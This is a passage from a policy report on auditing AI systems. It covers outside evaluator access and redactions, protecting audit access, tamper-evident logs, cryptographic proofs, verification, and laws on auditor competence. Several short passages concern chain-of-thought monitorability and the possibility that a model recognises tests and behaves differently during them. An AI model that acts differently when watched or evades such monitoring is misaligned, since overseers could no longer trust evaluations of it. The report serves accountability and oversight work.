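Other claims depend on information that experiments on the model would not easily supply. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, concluded that monitoring the written reasoning of the most advanced models was likely to work. It relied partly on confidential information about the models' architecture, which showed that they could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. It also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look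 legible, which are weaker evidence than the training records would be.

### What evaluators have received since 2024

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit requires more than querying a model. According to Hurel and colleagues' summary of the argument, testers can try only a limited number of inputs, their biases affect which inputs they choose, and they may misjudge why a model gave an answer if they don't know its design. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues reported that most outside assessments still relied on public information and publicly available products.

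A few evaluators have since received much more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and information on how staff used and monitored those models. The companies could redact their own confidential information but had no right to approve the final report. They could also withdraw without public notice before approving any disclosures, so readers cannot know whether another company joined and then withdrew.

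Staff interviews have been useful too. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about whether its training methods might make the chain of thought harder to monitor. A behaviour test would probably not have revealed these miscommunications.

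Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. It would instead show this material to evaluators and let them publish reasoned conclusions, which extends the secure-room arrangement to a whole company.

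*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an early case of such access, in which METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR's staff reviewed performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. However, METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

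Readers have little means of judging the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the information it removed could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Otherwise, the public might have assumed that the published evidence was complete.

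METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding a factor of two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Only someone with access to both versions could have noticed that the public sentence, though not false, sounded considerably more certain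 than the analysis behind it.

All of this access was voluntary. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models do commit to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but Hurel and colleagues note that nobody has settled what counts as sufficient. The phrase "reasonably necessary" in the Illinois Act is similarly open to dispute.

### Protecting what auditors see

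Developers have good reason to be careful about giving outsiders access to their models. In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Evaluators can also become targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds secrets from several developers at once would be a more attractive target than one that holds secrets from a single developer.

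The RUSI taskforce, which drew on 39 experts and three workshops and had support from Google, rated each type of access against risks such as theft of the model, tampering and stolen credentials. It rated the ability to alter a model's internals as the riskiest overall, and queries and test results as the least risky. Every type of access carried some risk. Even someone who can only send queries can use the answers to train a copy of the model, or look for ways past its safeguards.

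These ratings are expert judgements. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The worst rating also depends on the setting. An auditor who fine-tunes a separate copy in a sealed environment cannot change the model that customers use, and the taskforce recommends sealed environments for this purpose.

Its other recommendations combine technical, procedural and contractual measures. A developer can keep the weights on machines that block file exports, record every session and make the auditor's credentials expire automatically. Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a processor that other programs cannot read, can protect the weights while the auditor runs the model. Contracts can require the auditor to destroy data afterwards and report any breach. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it on site to only some members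 of the audit team, or letting an AI system analyse it and report a summary. Somebody would also have to check that AI system.

### Source code in a murder trial

Security terms can be so strict that the review becomes worthless. This was the central dispute in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), in which the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court considered a prosecution for a fatal shooting in Jersey City. Some of the DNA samples were too small or too mixed for traditional analysis, so the prosecution relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how much more probable a sample is if a particular person contributed to it than if an unrelated person did. Its maker, Cybergenetics, treated the source code as a trade secret.

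The company offered to let a defence expert inspect the code, but only under supervision and video recording, on a computer that accepted no storage devices. The expert could not run the program, could take notes only by hand, and would automatically owe $1 million for a breach. The code had about 170,000 lines, and the company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read it. Perlin gave this estimate to argue that the defence did not need the code, but the court took it as proof that visual inspection was inadequate.

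Prosecutors also pointed to 36 validation studies. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh. Eighteen other courts had refused to order an independent review of the code, but according to the judges, none of them had examined whether the code correctly implemented the published method. The court cited a New York DNA program whose code turned out not to work as intended once experts could inspect it. It also mentioned errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, although STRmix (2021) replied that some of what outside groups had told the court about its software was incorrect.

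The judges held that the defence was entitled to the code, and to records of testing, design and bugs, under a protective order. A defendant must first show a particular need for the material, and Pickett had done so. The judges left the details of the order to the trial judge but criticised the automatic fine. They noted that a model order for patent cases in California had no such term and allowed experts to print parts of the code. According to Cybergenetics, the State asked the judges to reconsider, arguing that they had improperly disregarded rulings from other jurisdictions.

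The decision rests on a defendant's right to challenge the evidence against him, so an auditor of a private lender could not simply invoke it, but its reasoning about inspection applies more widely. An auditor would learn almost nothing by reading a model's weights, so an inspection room where she may look at the file but not run the model would give her little more than nominal access. The limits on notes and copying that the Illinois Act permits raise the same concern.

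### Matching the tested version to the deployed one

A claim can be verified only if it is definite enough to check. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly confirm or refute. A developer could make such a claim by stating, for example, "Version 4.1 refused 980 of 1,000 dangerous requests in our May test, and it is the version our customers use."

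An auditor can check the second half of the claim by comparing cryptographic fingerprints. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, which serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing a single weight in the file would almost certainly produce a completely different one. The auditor calculates the fingerprint of the file she tested and compares it with that of the file on the servers that answer customers. If the two match, she can treat the files as identical. The comparison should also cover the filters, settings and standing instructions, since a change to any of these can alter what customers see.

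A dishonest developer could send the auditor the fingerprint of the approved file while running a different file on its servers. To check, the auditor can pick a server and watch staff calculate the fingerprint there. She can also rely on a processor that signs a statement of what software it has loaded, though she then has to trust the processor's maker.

A mismatch also needs interpretation. If a developer compresses a model to make it run faster, its fingerprint changes even if its answers barely change. The auditor then knows that her results may not apply, but she has to repeat at least some of the tests to find out whether the difference matters.

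In the Pickett case, the campaign group Upturn pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used on the evidence was newer than all 36 validation studies the prosecution had cited. Comparing versions takes little effort, and here it undermined those studies as support for the version used.

A matching fingerprint does not prove that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in cars behaved differently under test conditions. Fingerprints would not have exposed the fraud, because the same software ran in the laboratory and on the road. They also cannot rule out that an AI model recognises tests and behaves differently during them.

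### Detecting changes to a log

An auditor who examines past decisions relies on a log that someone may have edited. A hash chain makes later edits detectable by calculating each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 600. Its log has three entries: 612, approved; 648, refused; and 701, approved. To keep the arithmetic simple, the chain covers only the scores and uses a toy rule. Starting with a fingerprint of zero, the lender multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the new score and keeps the last three digits. At the end of the day it sends the last fingerprint, 921, to the auditor.

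The refusal of the applicant who scored 648 breaks the lender's own rule. Months later an employee hides this by changing 648 to 548:

| Entry | Original calculation | Fingerprint | Calculation after the edit | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 × 0 + 612 = 612 | 612 | 31 × 0 + 612 = 612 | 612 |
| 2 | 31 × 612 + 648 = 19,620 | 620 | 31 × 612 + 548 = 19,520 | 520 |
| 3 | 31 × 620 + 701 = 19,921 | 921 | 31 × 520 + 701 = 16,821 | 821 |

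If the employee changes only the score, the fingerprint stored beside it no longer matches. If he also recalculates the whole chain, it ends in 821 instead of the 921 that the auditor holds. He would avoid detection only if nobody outside the lender had kept the original number. A law that requires tamper-evident logs should therefore also require companies to deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider often, because an entry can be changed without detection until a fingerprint covering it has been deposited.

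The toy rule is easy to cheat. If the employee also changed the third score from 701 to 801, the calculation would give 31 × 520 + 801 = 16,921, and the chain would end in 921 again. Real systems use cryptographic hash functions, which are designed to make such a match infeasible to find. They hash the whole entry, including the time, the inputs, the model version and the decision.

A log can have an unbroken chain and still be wrong or incomplete. The fingerprints will all match even if the lender entered the wrong score on the first day or never logged an application. The auditor can test for this by starting with records from outside the log, such as rejection letters that applicants received, and looking for the matching entries.

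### Rerunning tests and tracing results

The auditor can check the developer's figure of 980 refusals by repeating part of the test. She should choose the sample herself, at random, after the developer has handed over its results. A credit model normally gives the same score for the same input, so any difference from the reported score needs an explanation. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of its results, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false result about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95).

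General-purpose models' answers vary, so the auditor has to compare rates. If the model really refuses 98 per cent of these requests, she should see about 196 refusals in 200, and chance alone would seldom produce fewer than 192. A result of 180 would suggest that something was different, perhaps the settings, the scoring or the version, but it would not by itself prove dishonesty.

To find out whether a developer ran a test more often than it admitted, the auditor has to trace the published figure back through the summary, the scored answers and the raw output to the record of the model version, then work forward from the complete list of runs to the published report. Repeating the test would not show this. If she found three runs, with 941, 962 and 980 refusals, and the developer had published only the last, the published figure would be accurate but badly misleading.

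Tracing also shows whether genuine evidence supports the conclusion drawn from it. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic risk report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One piece of evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and level of detail, but did not suggest that anyone had falsified the answers. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

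### Proof without disclosure

Cryptography can make some checks possible even when an auditor has no access to the model. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed that public bodies and companies use cryptography to prove that they had applied the same rules to everyone, without publishing those rules.

Before making any decisions, the lender commits to its model by combining it with a long random number, calculating the fingerprint of both together and publishing the result. It cannot later substitute another model without being caught, because the fingerprint would change. The random number keeps the content secret. Without it, anyone could discover a committed cut-off between 300 and 850 by calculating the fingerprints of all 551 possible values and looking for the match.

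The lender then adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scaramuzza and colleagues write the statement as:

C(x, w) = y

Here C is the computation, x is what the auditor may see, w is the secret and y is the result. If a lender refuses an applicant, x could be the published commitment and her application, w could be the model's weights and the random number, and y could be the refusal. The proof shows that the lender knows some w that fits the commitment and leads to this refusal.

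To produce the proof, software rewrites the computation as a long series of additions and multiplications, using tables of permitted values for steps that do not fit this form. The software then encodes the series in polynomials, and the lender commits to them before the auditor's software checks them at a few random points. A few points are enough because two different polynomials of degree d can have the same value at no more than d points. With a degree of one million and 10¹⁸ points to choose from, a false polynomial would have at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing one check.

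Scaramuzza and colleagues built a framework that makes such proofs a repeatable part of developing and running a model, and applied it to an audit of financial risk models. They tested it on models for tabular data, like those a lender might use, and on MobileNet v2, a compact image model. They conclude that full proofs suit on-demand audits, where the auditor asks about a limited number of computations.

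Proving every answer of a busy service would take far more computation, so other researchers have looked for compromises. IMMACULATE proves only a random sample of answers and ties the rest to a hash chain. Scaramuzza and colleagues report that this reduces the computation per request by orders of magnitude, but the auditor gets a statistical guarantee instead of a proof for each answer. Priveri splits the work between parties who must not collude. On a language model with 7 billion weights, it takes about 22 seconds per token, or piece of text, so an answer of 200 tokens would take over an hour. A full proof would require substantially more computation.

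Proofs may become easier to produce, but a more basic limit on what they can show will remain. A proof can show that the committed model gave a ratio of approval rates of 0.83 on a committed set of applications, but not that the set was complete, that the applicants' incomes were correct or that this ratio was the right test of discrimination. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore describe their proofs as evidence that human auditors can use to judge compliance.

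### Formal verification

A zero-knowledge proof covers particular computations that have already taken place. Formal verification aims to prove that a system has a property for every input in a defined range, including inputs nobody has tried.

For a small network, a verifier can work out the range of each unit's output in turn. Suppose a unit calculates 2a − b and replaces any negative result with zero. If a is between 1.0 and 1.1 and b is between 0.5 and 0.6, the output must be between 1.4 and 1.7. If the lender approves everything above 1.2, every applicant whose inputs fall within those ranges will get a loan. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues used more sophisticated methods to prove properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 such units.

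Verification quickly becomes harder as the network grows. Whenever a unit's result might be negative or positive, the verifier may have to consider both cases, so 50 such units allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations (about a quadrillion). Verifiers can often rule out most of these. They can also use looser limits, which are quicker to calculate but may be too wide to prove anything useful.

Better software and faster computers can help with verifying larger models. They help less with a general-purpose model, because someone must first define the property to be verified in mathematical terms. "The score stays above 1.2" is easy to define, but nobody has an exact definition, covering every possible conversation, of meaningful help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon.

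## Who is competent to audit an AI system

Because nobody can define dangerous help with weapons precisely enough for a computer to check, people have to judge it. They choose the test questions, judge whether an answer would really help a criminal, and decide whether the evidence supports a finding. A law that requires audits therefore needs some way to tell who can do this work.

### The expertise an audit needs

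An AI audit draws on knowledge of machine learning, the field of use, testing and statistics, audit method, and law. A machine learning specialist knows that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour and that poor prompts can make a model seem less capable than it is. But she may need a virologist to judge whether an answer about viruses would help somebody make a weapon or only repeats a textbook.

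An auditor needs statistical training as well as knowledge of the field where the system is used. The officer who reviewed facial recognition alerts in South Wales presumably understood policing, but he lacked the figures to judge whether the system was biased, and someone with statistical training would have noticed this.

Audit method is a separate skill. An experienced auditor picks her own sample, traces a published figure back to the raw output and keeps records that let somebody else check her work. A good researcher may never have done this at a company that would prefer a favourable result. Lawyers have to turn a legal duty into something their colleagues can test, for example by deciding whether a lender must compare all men and women or only those with similar incomes.

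*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study for CDT and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on interviews with 15 people who work in AI assurance or know it well. The interviewees broadly agreed that the work needs technical knowledge, a grasp of law and policy, and experience of risk management. They disagreed about how to apply these skills and about which activities count as AI assurance. They thought one person was unlikely to have deep expertise in every area, so they preferred teams of specialists to generalists.

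Groves and colleagues point out that the members of an audit team have to be able to explain their work to each other, and that some firms may not be able to afford all the people they need. A lawyer and a data scientist might each assume the other had checked whether the test measured what the law requires.

An auditor's competence also depends on the type of system being audited. One interviewee described the methods for evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that ten years of auditing credit models should not automatically qualify a firm to audit a frontier developer.

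### Four ways for the law to recognise competence

Legislators can require in general terms that auditors be competent, set up a register of auditors, have a public authority designate them, or rely on accreditation to a published standard. These approaches differ mainly in who assesses an auditor's competence and when.

| Route | Who judges competence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General clause | The company that hires the auditor, then an official or court if somebody objects | A poor auditor may work for years before anyone objects |
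| Registration | Possibly nobody in advance, though the state can remove an auditor later | The public may mistake the register for a list of approved firms |
| State designation | A public authority, on the basis of an application | The authority needs experts of its own |
| Accreditation | A specialist body that checks audit firms against a standard | The standard may not exist, or may cover different work |

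Illinois uses a general clause that requires "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", so the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor qualifies. This costs the state almost nothing and lets new kinds of firm qualify. It works best when the developer wants a demanding auditor, but a developer facing a penalty may not want one.

### California's register

California's AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, it prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

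A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has set up for an AI system and needs in order to comply with state law. An earlier draft, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, covered only audits that a state statute required. The final wording looks broader, so a firm will probably have to register even if a frontier developer voluntarily hires it to check the controls behind the safety framework that California requires the developer to publish.

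Other work may fall outside the definition. A test of what a model knows about viruses does not assess a company's controls, unless it is part of a wider audit. "State law" in a California statute presumably means California law, so an auditor who checked a developer only against the Illinois Act might not need to register. In practice, though, many of the same controls serve both laws.

To register, an auditor must give the agency:

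- its name and contact details;
- the California laws under which it conducts covered audits;
- any relevant certifications or accreditations;
- a description of itself and its services in no more than 500 words;
- a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards it applies and describes the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods.

The agency publishes this information, though auditors may redact trade secrets from the procedure.

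AB 1405 also requires registered auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and to keep the evidence for their results for at least ten years. The people assigned to an audit must collectively have the knowledge and skills to perform it competently, including any specialised expertise the subject requires. This collective requirement matches what the interviewees told Groves and colleagues, and it recognises that probably no single expert has all the necessary skills.

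The auditor has to give the auditee a report that contains:

- the scope and objectives of the audit;
- the results and the documents needed to show their basis;
- measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, where appropriate;
- whether the auditee has put in place and followed its internal safety standards, as far as these fall within the scope;
- the limitations of the audit, including anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access;
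- a signed and dated statement that the audit met the requirements of AB 1405.

The item on limitations is especially valuable. An auditor who could read a developer's policies but not run its model has to say so, so that readers do not mistake a review of documents for a test of the model's behaviour.

### Whether registration shows competence

Registration under AB 1405 shows that an auditor has filed some information, not that it is competent, because registering requires no examination, minimum experience or review of past work. The agency must publish a statement that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement.

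Some people will probably mistake registration for a licence. Registered auditors must display their number on all advertisements for covered audits, which may encourage the mistake. People already overestimate how much AI tools are checked. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools needed certification before reaching the market.

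The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, raised a related objection to an earlier draft. According to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal, its representative called the bill premature and warned that a register without clear standards would promote audits of questionable quality. The concern about standards is still partly valid, because the final law requires auditors to follow suitable standards only where these exist.

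A register can still do some good. Clients and rival firms can compare the published procedures, and if an auditor advertises a bias test as highly accurate, these readers can look up the basis for that claim. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. An auditor that violates the rules can be removed from the register and referred to the Attorney General, after it has had a chance to correct or contest the violation.

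But this system depends on complaints, and AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the auditee, not to the public. A company that wanted a lenient audit and got one is unlikely to report its auditor, and outsiders may never see the work.

An examination would help, and the state would learn more from a practical one than from a written one, which would mostly test knowledge that soon goes out of date. The agency could prepare a credit model and a set of company records with ten planted faults, such as a missing approval or a test run on the wrong version, and see how many an applicant finds. AB 1405 lets the agency adopt regulations and further standards of competence, so the agency might be able to introduce such an examination without a new statute.

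### The accountants' route

Licensed accountants must register under AB 1405 like other auditors, but the law deems them to satisfy its rules on independence and competence if they follow California's accountancy law and the ethical code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). On the same condition, the law deems their reports to meet its requirements, provided that each report addresses the required subject matter. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken AB 1405, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

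There is a reasonable case for letting accountants audit AI systems. A covered AI audit mainly concerns internal controls, and accountants have long experience of asking who approved a decision and looking for proof. They know how to document evidence, and they can lose their licences for serious misconduct. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought that professionals with assurance experience from fields such as finance or cybersecurity were best suited to bring it to AI. The AICPA's code also requires professional competence and due care, so accountants are not free to ignore what they don't know.

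One argument against having accountants audit AI systems is that they can qualify without studying machine learning. Audit teams usually hire a specialist to fill such a gap, but somebody on the team has to know enough to question the specialist's work. Suppose a frontier developer promised to test its model thoroughly for hacking ability. An accountant could establish that staff ran the test, that a manager signed it off and that the published score matched the log. But she would need help from somebody who had run such tests to judge whether the testers had tried hard enough to draw out the ability.

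AB 1405 may also make this weakness harder to correct. It treats licensed accountants as automatically complying with any further standards of competence that the agency adopts. Read literally, if the agency used those standards to introduce a practical test for AI auditors, a small firm of machine learning specialists would have to take it but licensed accountants would not. A complaint that an accountant had misjudged a model would also go to a board whose expertise is in accountancy.

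The arrangement therefore seems sensible for audit method but doubtful for technical knowledge. A legislature could accept the profession's rules on evidence and reporting while still requiring every audit team, including an accountant's, to show that it understands the kind of system it audits.

### Designation by a public authority

California's other law of September 2026 gives the state a more active role. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) defines an independent verification organisation (IVO) as an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and identifying the metrics and methods for doing so.

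Applicants must submit their qualifications, their proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, and any documents the agency needs to verify the application. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether an applicant can assess the risks of a system in operation, engages people with sufficient technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. It must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance after a misleading audit report, poor record-keeping or a lapse in cybersecurity.

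Designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO) under SB 813 is closer to a test of competence than registration is, because officials look at how an applicant works before they approve it. Much still depends on the criteria, which the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write. The bill sets no date for the first designation and does not require any company to hire an IVO. The legislature also dropped an earlier plan to give certified developers an advantage in lawsuits. For now, an organisation would apply mainly for the reputation, or because it hopes later laws will refer to IVOs.

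The agency must convene working groups on the standards and criteria, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Much of the relevant knowledge is inside those companies, so it would be hard to leave them out. Including competitors may stop one developer from writing rules that suit only itself, but it offers less protection when every developer would prefer an undemanding auditor.

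The state also needs people who can judge the applicants. Virginia considered a similar arrangement earlier in the year. Under the original version of HB 797, the Virginia Information Technologies Agency would have licensed IVOs with the help of an advisory board, according to a summary by the legislation tracker VPAP (2026). Before passing the bill, legislators replaced the licensing plan with the study that CCIA presented as a model for Illinois.

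The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directs the commission to study whether a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be feasible and what it would cost. If the commission recommends a framework, it must also study licensing and whether the technology agency could run it. The commission's report was due by 1 November 2026.

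Two weeks before that date, Mirshahi (2026) reported in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* that the state had unclear rules on AI and no guidance on assessing its risks. The agency would probably need more expertise before it could license auditors.

The EU has used designation for much longer, and its notified bodies already assess products such as medical devices. Under Article 31 of the AI Act, a notified body must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant types of AI system, of data and of the Act's requirements. It may use outside specialists, but it must be competent to evaluate their work itself. California could apply this last rule to accountants, so that an accountancy firm could bring in a machine learning expert but would have to understand the expert's conclusions before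 accepting them.

### Standards and professional certificates

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) is an international standard for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. It sets general and specific requirements for technical competence, rules on the use of outside experts, and a method for working out how long an audit should take. According to a note in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025), accreditation bodies can use the standard as their criteria.

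The requirement on time matters because even a well-qualified team can do little in two days. But the standard covers certification against ISO/IEC 42001, which concerns how an organisation manages AI. A firm accredited under it has shown that it can audit an organisation's procedures, but not that it can get past a model's safeguards or design a fair test of a credit model.

Several people whom Groves and colleagues interviewed doubted that meeting ISO/IEC 42001 showed much. One said that a company could meet some of the standard's criteria with very little work or an enormous amount, and that "I could build a Walmart between the two". An auditor can therefore be fully competent to apply a standard and still learn little from it about whether a system is safe.

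The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three measures the government could support to improve the quality of auditors: certifying or registering individuals, certifying particular procedures such as bias audits, and accrediting whole firms. It concludes that accreditation would have limited effect for now, because few suitable standards exist. Certifying procedures might also give the impression that experts agree on methods when they do not.

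The government preferred to build a profession, perhaps starting with auditors, but thought it too early for a regulated body. Existing certificates are hard to judge, and no organisation accredited by the national accreditation service issues one. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms rely on training their own AI auditors because useful courses are scarce and expensive. In June 2026 a consortium chaired by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, began work. Its first-year tasks include a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). A British professional certificate for AI auditors is therefore still some way off.

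Nearly everyone whom Groves and colleagues interviewed favoured some form of certification or accreditation, but they disagreed about who should provide it, and many suggested their own organisation. Experienced practitioners may see no reason to get a certificate, so having one could become a sign of inexperience. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certificates for different specialisms, which would at least prevent someone qualified to audit one kind of system from being treated as qualified to audit them all.

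The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) lets the developers that sign it choose their outside evaluators. To be suitable under the code, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned, skill and experience in testing models, and adequate information security. The code's examples of suitable qualifications for the teams that run evaluations include a doctorate or equivalent research experience, having designed a peer-reviewed or widely used test, and three years' work in a relevant field.

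These criteria have the advantage of accepting practical achievement in place of a formal title. They also allow for a shortage of qualified outside evaluators. A developer that looks for them early and fails to appoint any may go ahead without them, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account. The fewer competent evaluators there are, the more often developers will be able to use this exception.

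### How courts test an expert's method

Certificates and designations cover an auditor's qualifications, but a qualified auditor can still use a bad method. American federal courts face a similar problem when deciding which expert witnesses a jury may hear. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a person can qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, but the judge must also find that the testimony is based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

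The Supreme Court explained how to judge a method in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Among other things, a judge may ask:

- whether people can test the method, and have done so;
- whether other specialists have reviewed it before publication;
- how often it gives wrong results, and whether standards control its use;
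- how widely specialists in the field accept it.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the court applied this approach to an engineer who blamed a fatal crash on a defective tyre. The judges did not doubt his qualifications, which included a master's degree and ten years at Michelin. But they upheld the decision to exclude his evidence because it was not clear that his method of telling a defect from misuse, largely by looking at the tyre and feeling it, was reliable enough to support his conclusion.

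The same questions would suit an AI audit. Suppose a highly qualified auditor uses an AI model to search 10,000 of a lender's rejection letters for signs of bias, and it finds none. To judge this result, a reader needs to know how the model performed when she tested it on letters that people had already identified as biased, not what degrees she holds. If the model missed 40 out of 100 of those letters, finding no bias in the lender's letters is much weaker evidence than it appears to be.

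This approach also works in a field that has no established profession, and it gives a newcomer with a sound method a fair chance. But courts depend on an opponent who has a reason to find mistakes and can hire another expert to look for them, and auditors don't ordinarily face cross-examination. Peer review can also be a weak safeguard, especially when a method's maker writes most of the peer-reviewed studies of it, as in the New Jersey murder case.

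A regulator could put the *Daubert* questions to auditors before they start work. California already does some of this. AB 1405 requires auditors to describe the basis for claims about their methods, and SB 813 requires would-be IVOs to submit the methods themselves. Neither law expressly requires an error rate. Requiring every auditor to report how often its main tests miss known faults would probably give the public more information than a list of certificates.

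### Systems that outperform their examiners

Even the best-qualified examiner can be wrong when a system is better at the task than she is. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, provides evidence of this. Specialists contributed the problems and answers from their own areas. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

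The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a programming tool and web access, solved 49 of the 50 questions. The researchers had first marked several more of its answers wrong. The specialists had written the questions, so it would be hard to find better-qualified examiners, but when the researchers went back to them, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case.

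*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists re-examined answers that graders had marked wrong in six well-known sets of physics questions. In the three sets based on published exercises, they attributed 148 of 152 cases to faulty questions, reference answers or marking, and only four to the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

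Some of the corrected scores in that study may be too high. For four of the six sets, the physicists reviewed only the questions that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed on every attempt, and removed the flawed ones. This discarded failures but kept any wrong answers that had been marked correct because they matched a wrong reference answer. A set on condensed matter physics gives better evidence, because the physicists kept 49 of its 50 questions and repaired 29 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on that set rose from 61 to 87 per cent.

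For an auditor, such mistakes are most serious in a test for dangerous abilities, because they make the model look weaker than it is. Suppose the developer that promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 60 per cent on a virology test has a model that answers 66 of the 100 questions correctly. If the reference answers to 12 questions are wrong, and the model's correct answers are spread evenly, about 8 of them will be marked wrong (0.66 × 12 ≈ 8). The model then scores about 58 per cent, and the developer releases it without the safeguards.

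The physics results do not suggest that Astra would make a better auditor than a person. Chandra and colleagues ran each system only once in each setting and marked only its final answers. They also found current systems much worse at choosing interesting problems or changing direction when a problem proves too hard. Much of an auditor's work, such as deciding whether a manager had real power to stop a release, has no single answer to calculate.

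An examiner can also check some work that she could not have done herself. Chandra and colleagues mention that AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI released a formal proof, in which a computer can check every step. Similarly, an auditor who could not break into a server herself can confirm that a model did if she finds that it obtained a file only an intruder could have reached. Where possible, audits of very capable systems should use tasks like these, whose results take far less skill to check than to produce.

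Nobody can safely check a plan for a biological weapon by carrying it out, so experts still have to judge such answers. At least two of them should work out the reference answers separately, before they see the model's. If the model's answer differs from theirs, the auditor should consider whether the fault lies in the question, the reference answer, the marking or the model, which is how Ansari and colleagues sorted their cases. She should also have experts recheck a sample of the answers marked right, and publish the scores before and after any corrections. Otherwise experts might revise their answers only when a persuasive answer from the model contradicts theirs, and the corrections would always favour the model.

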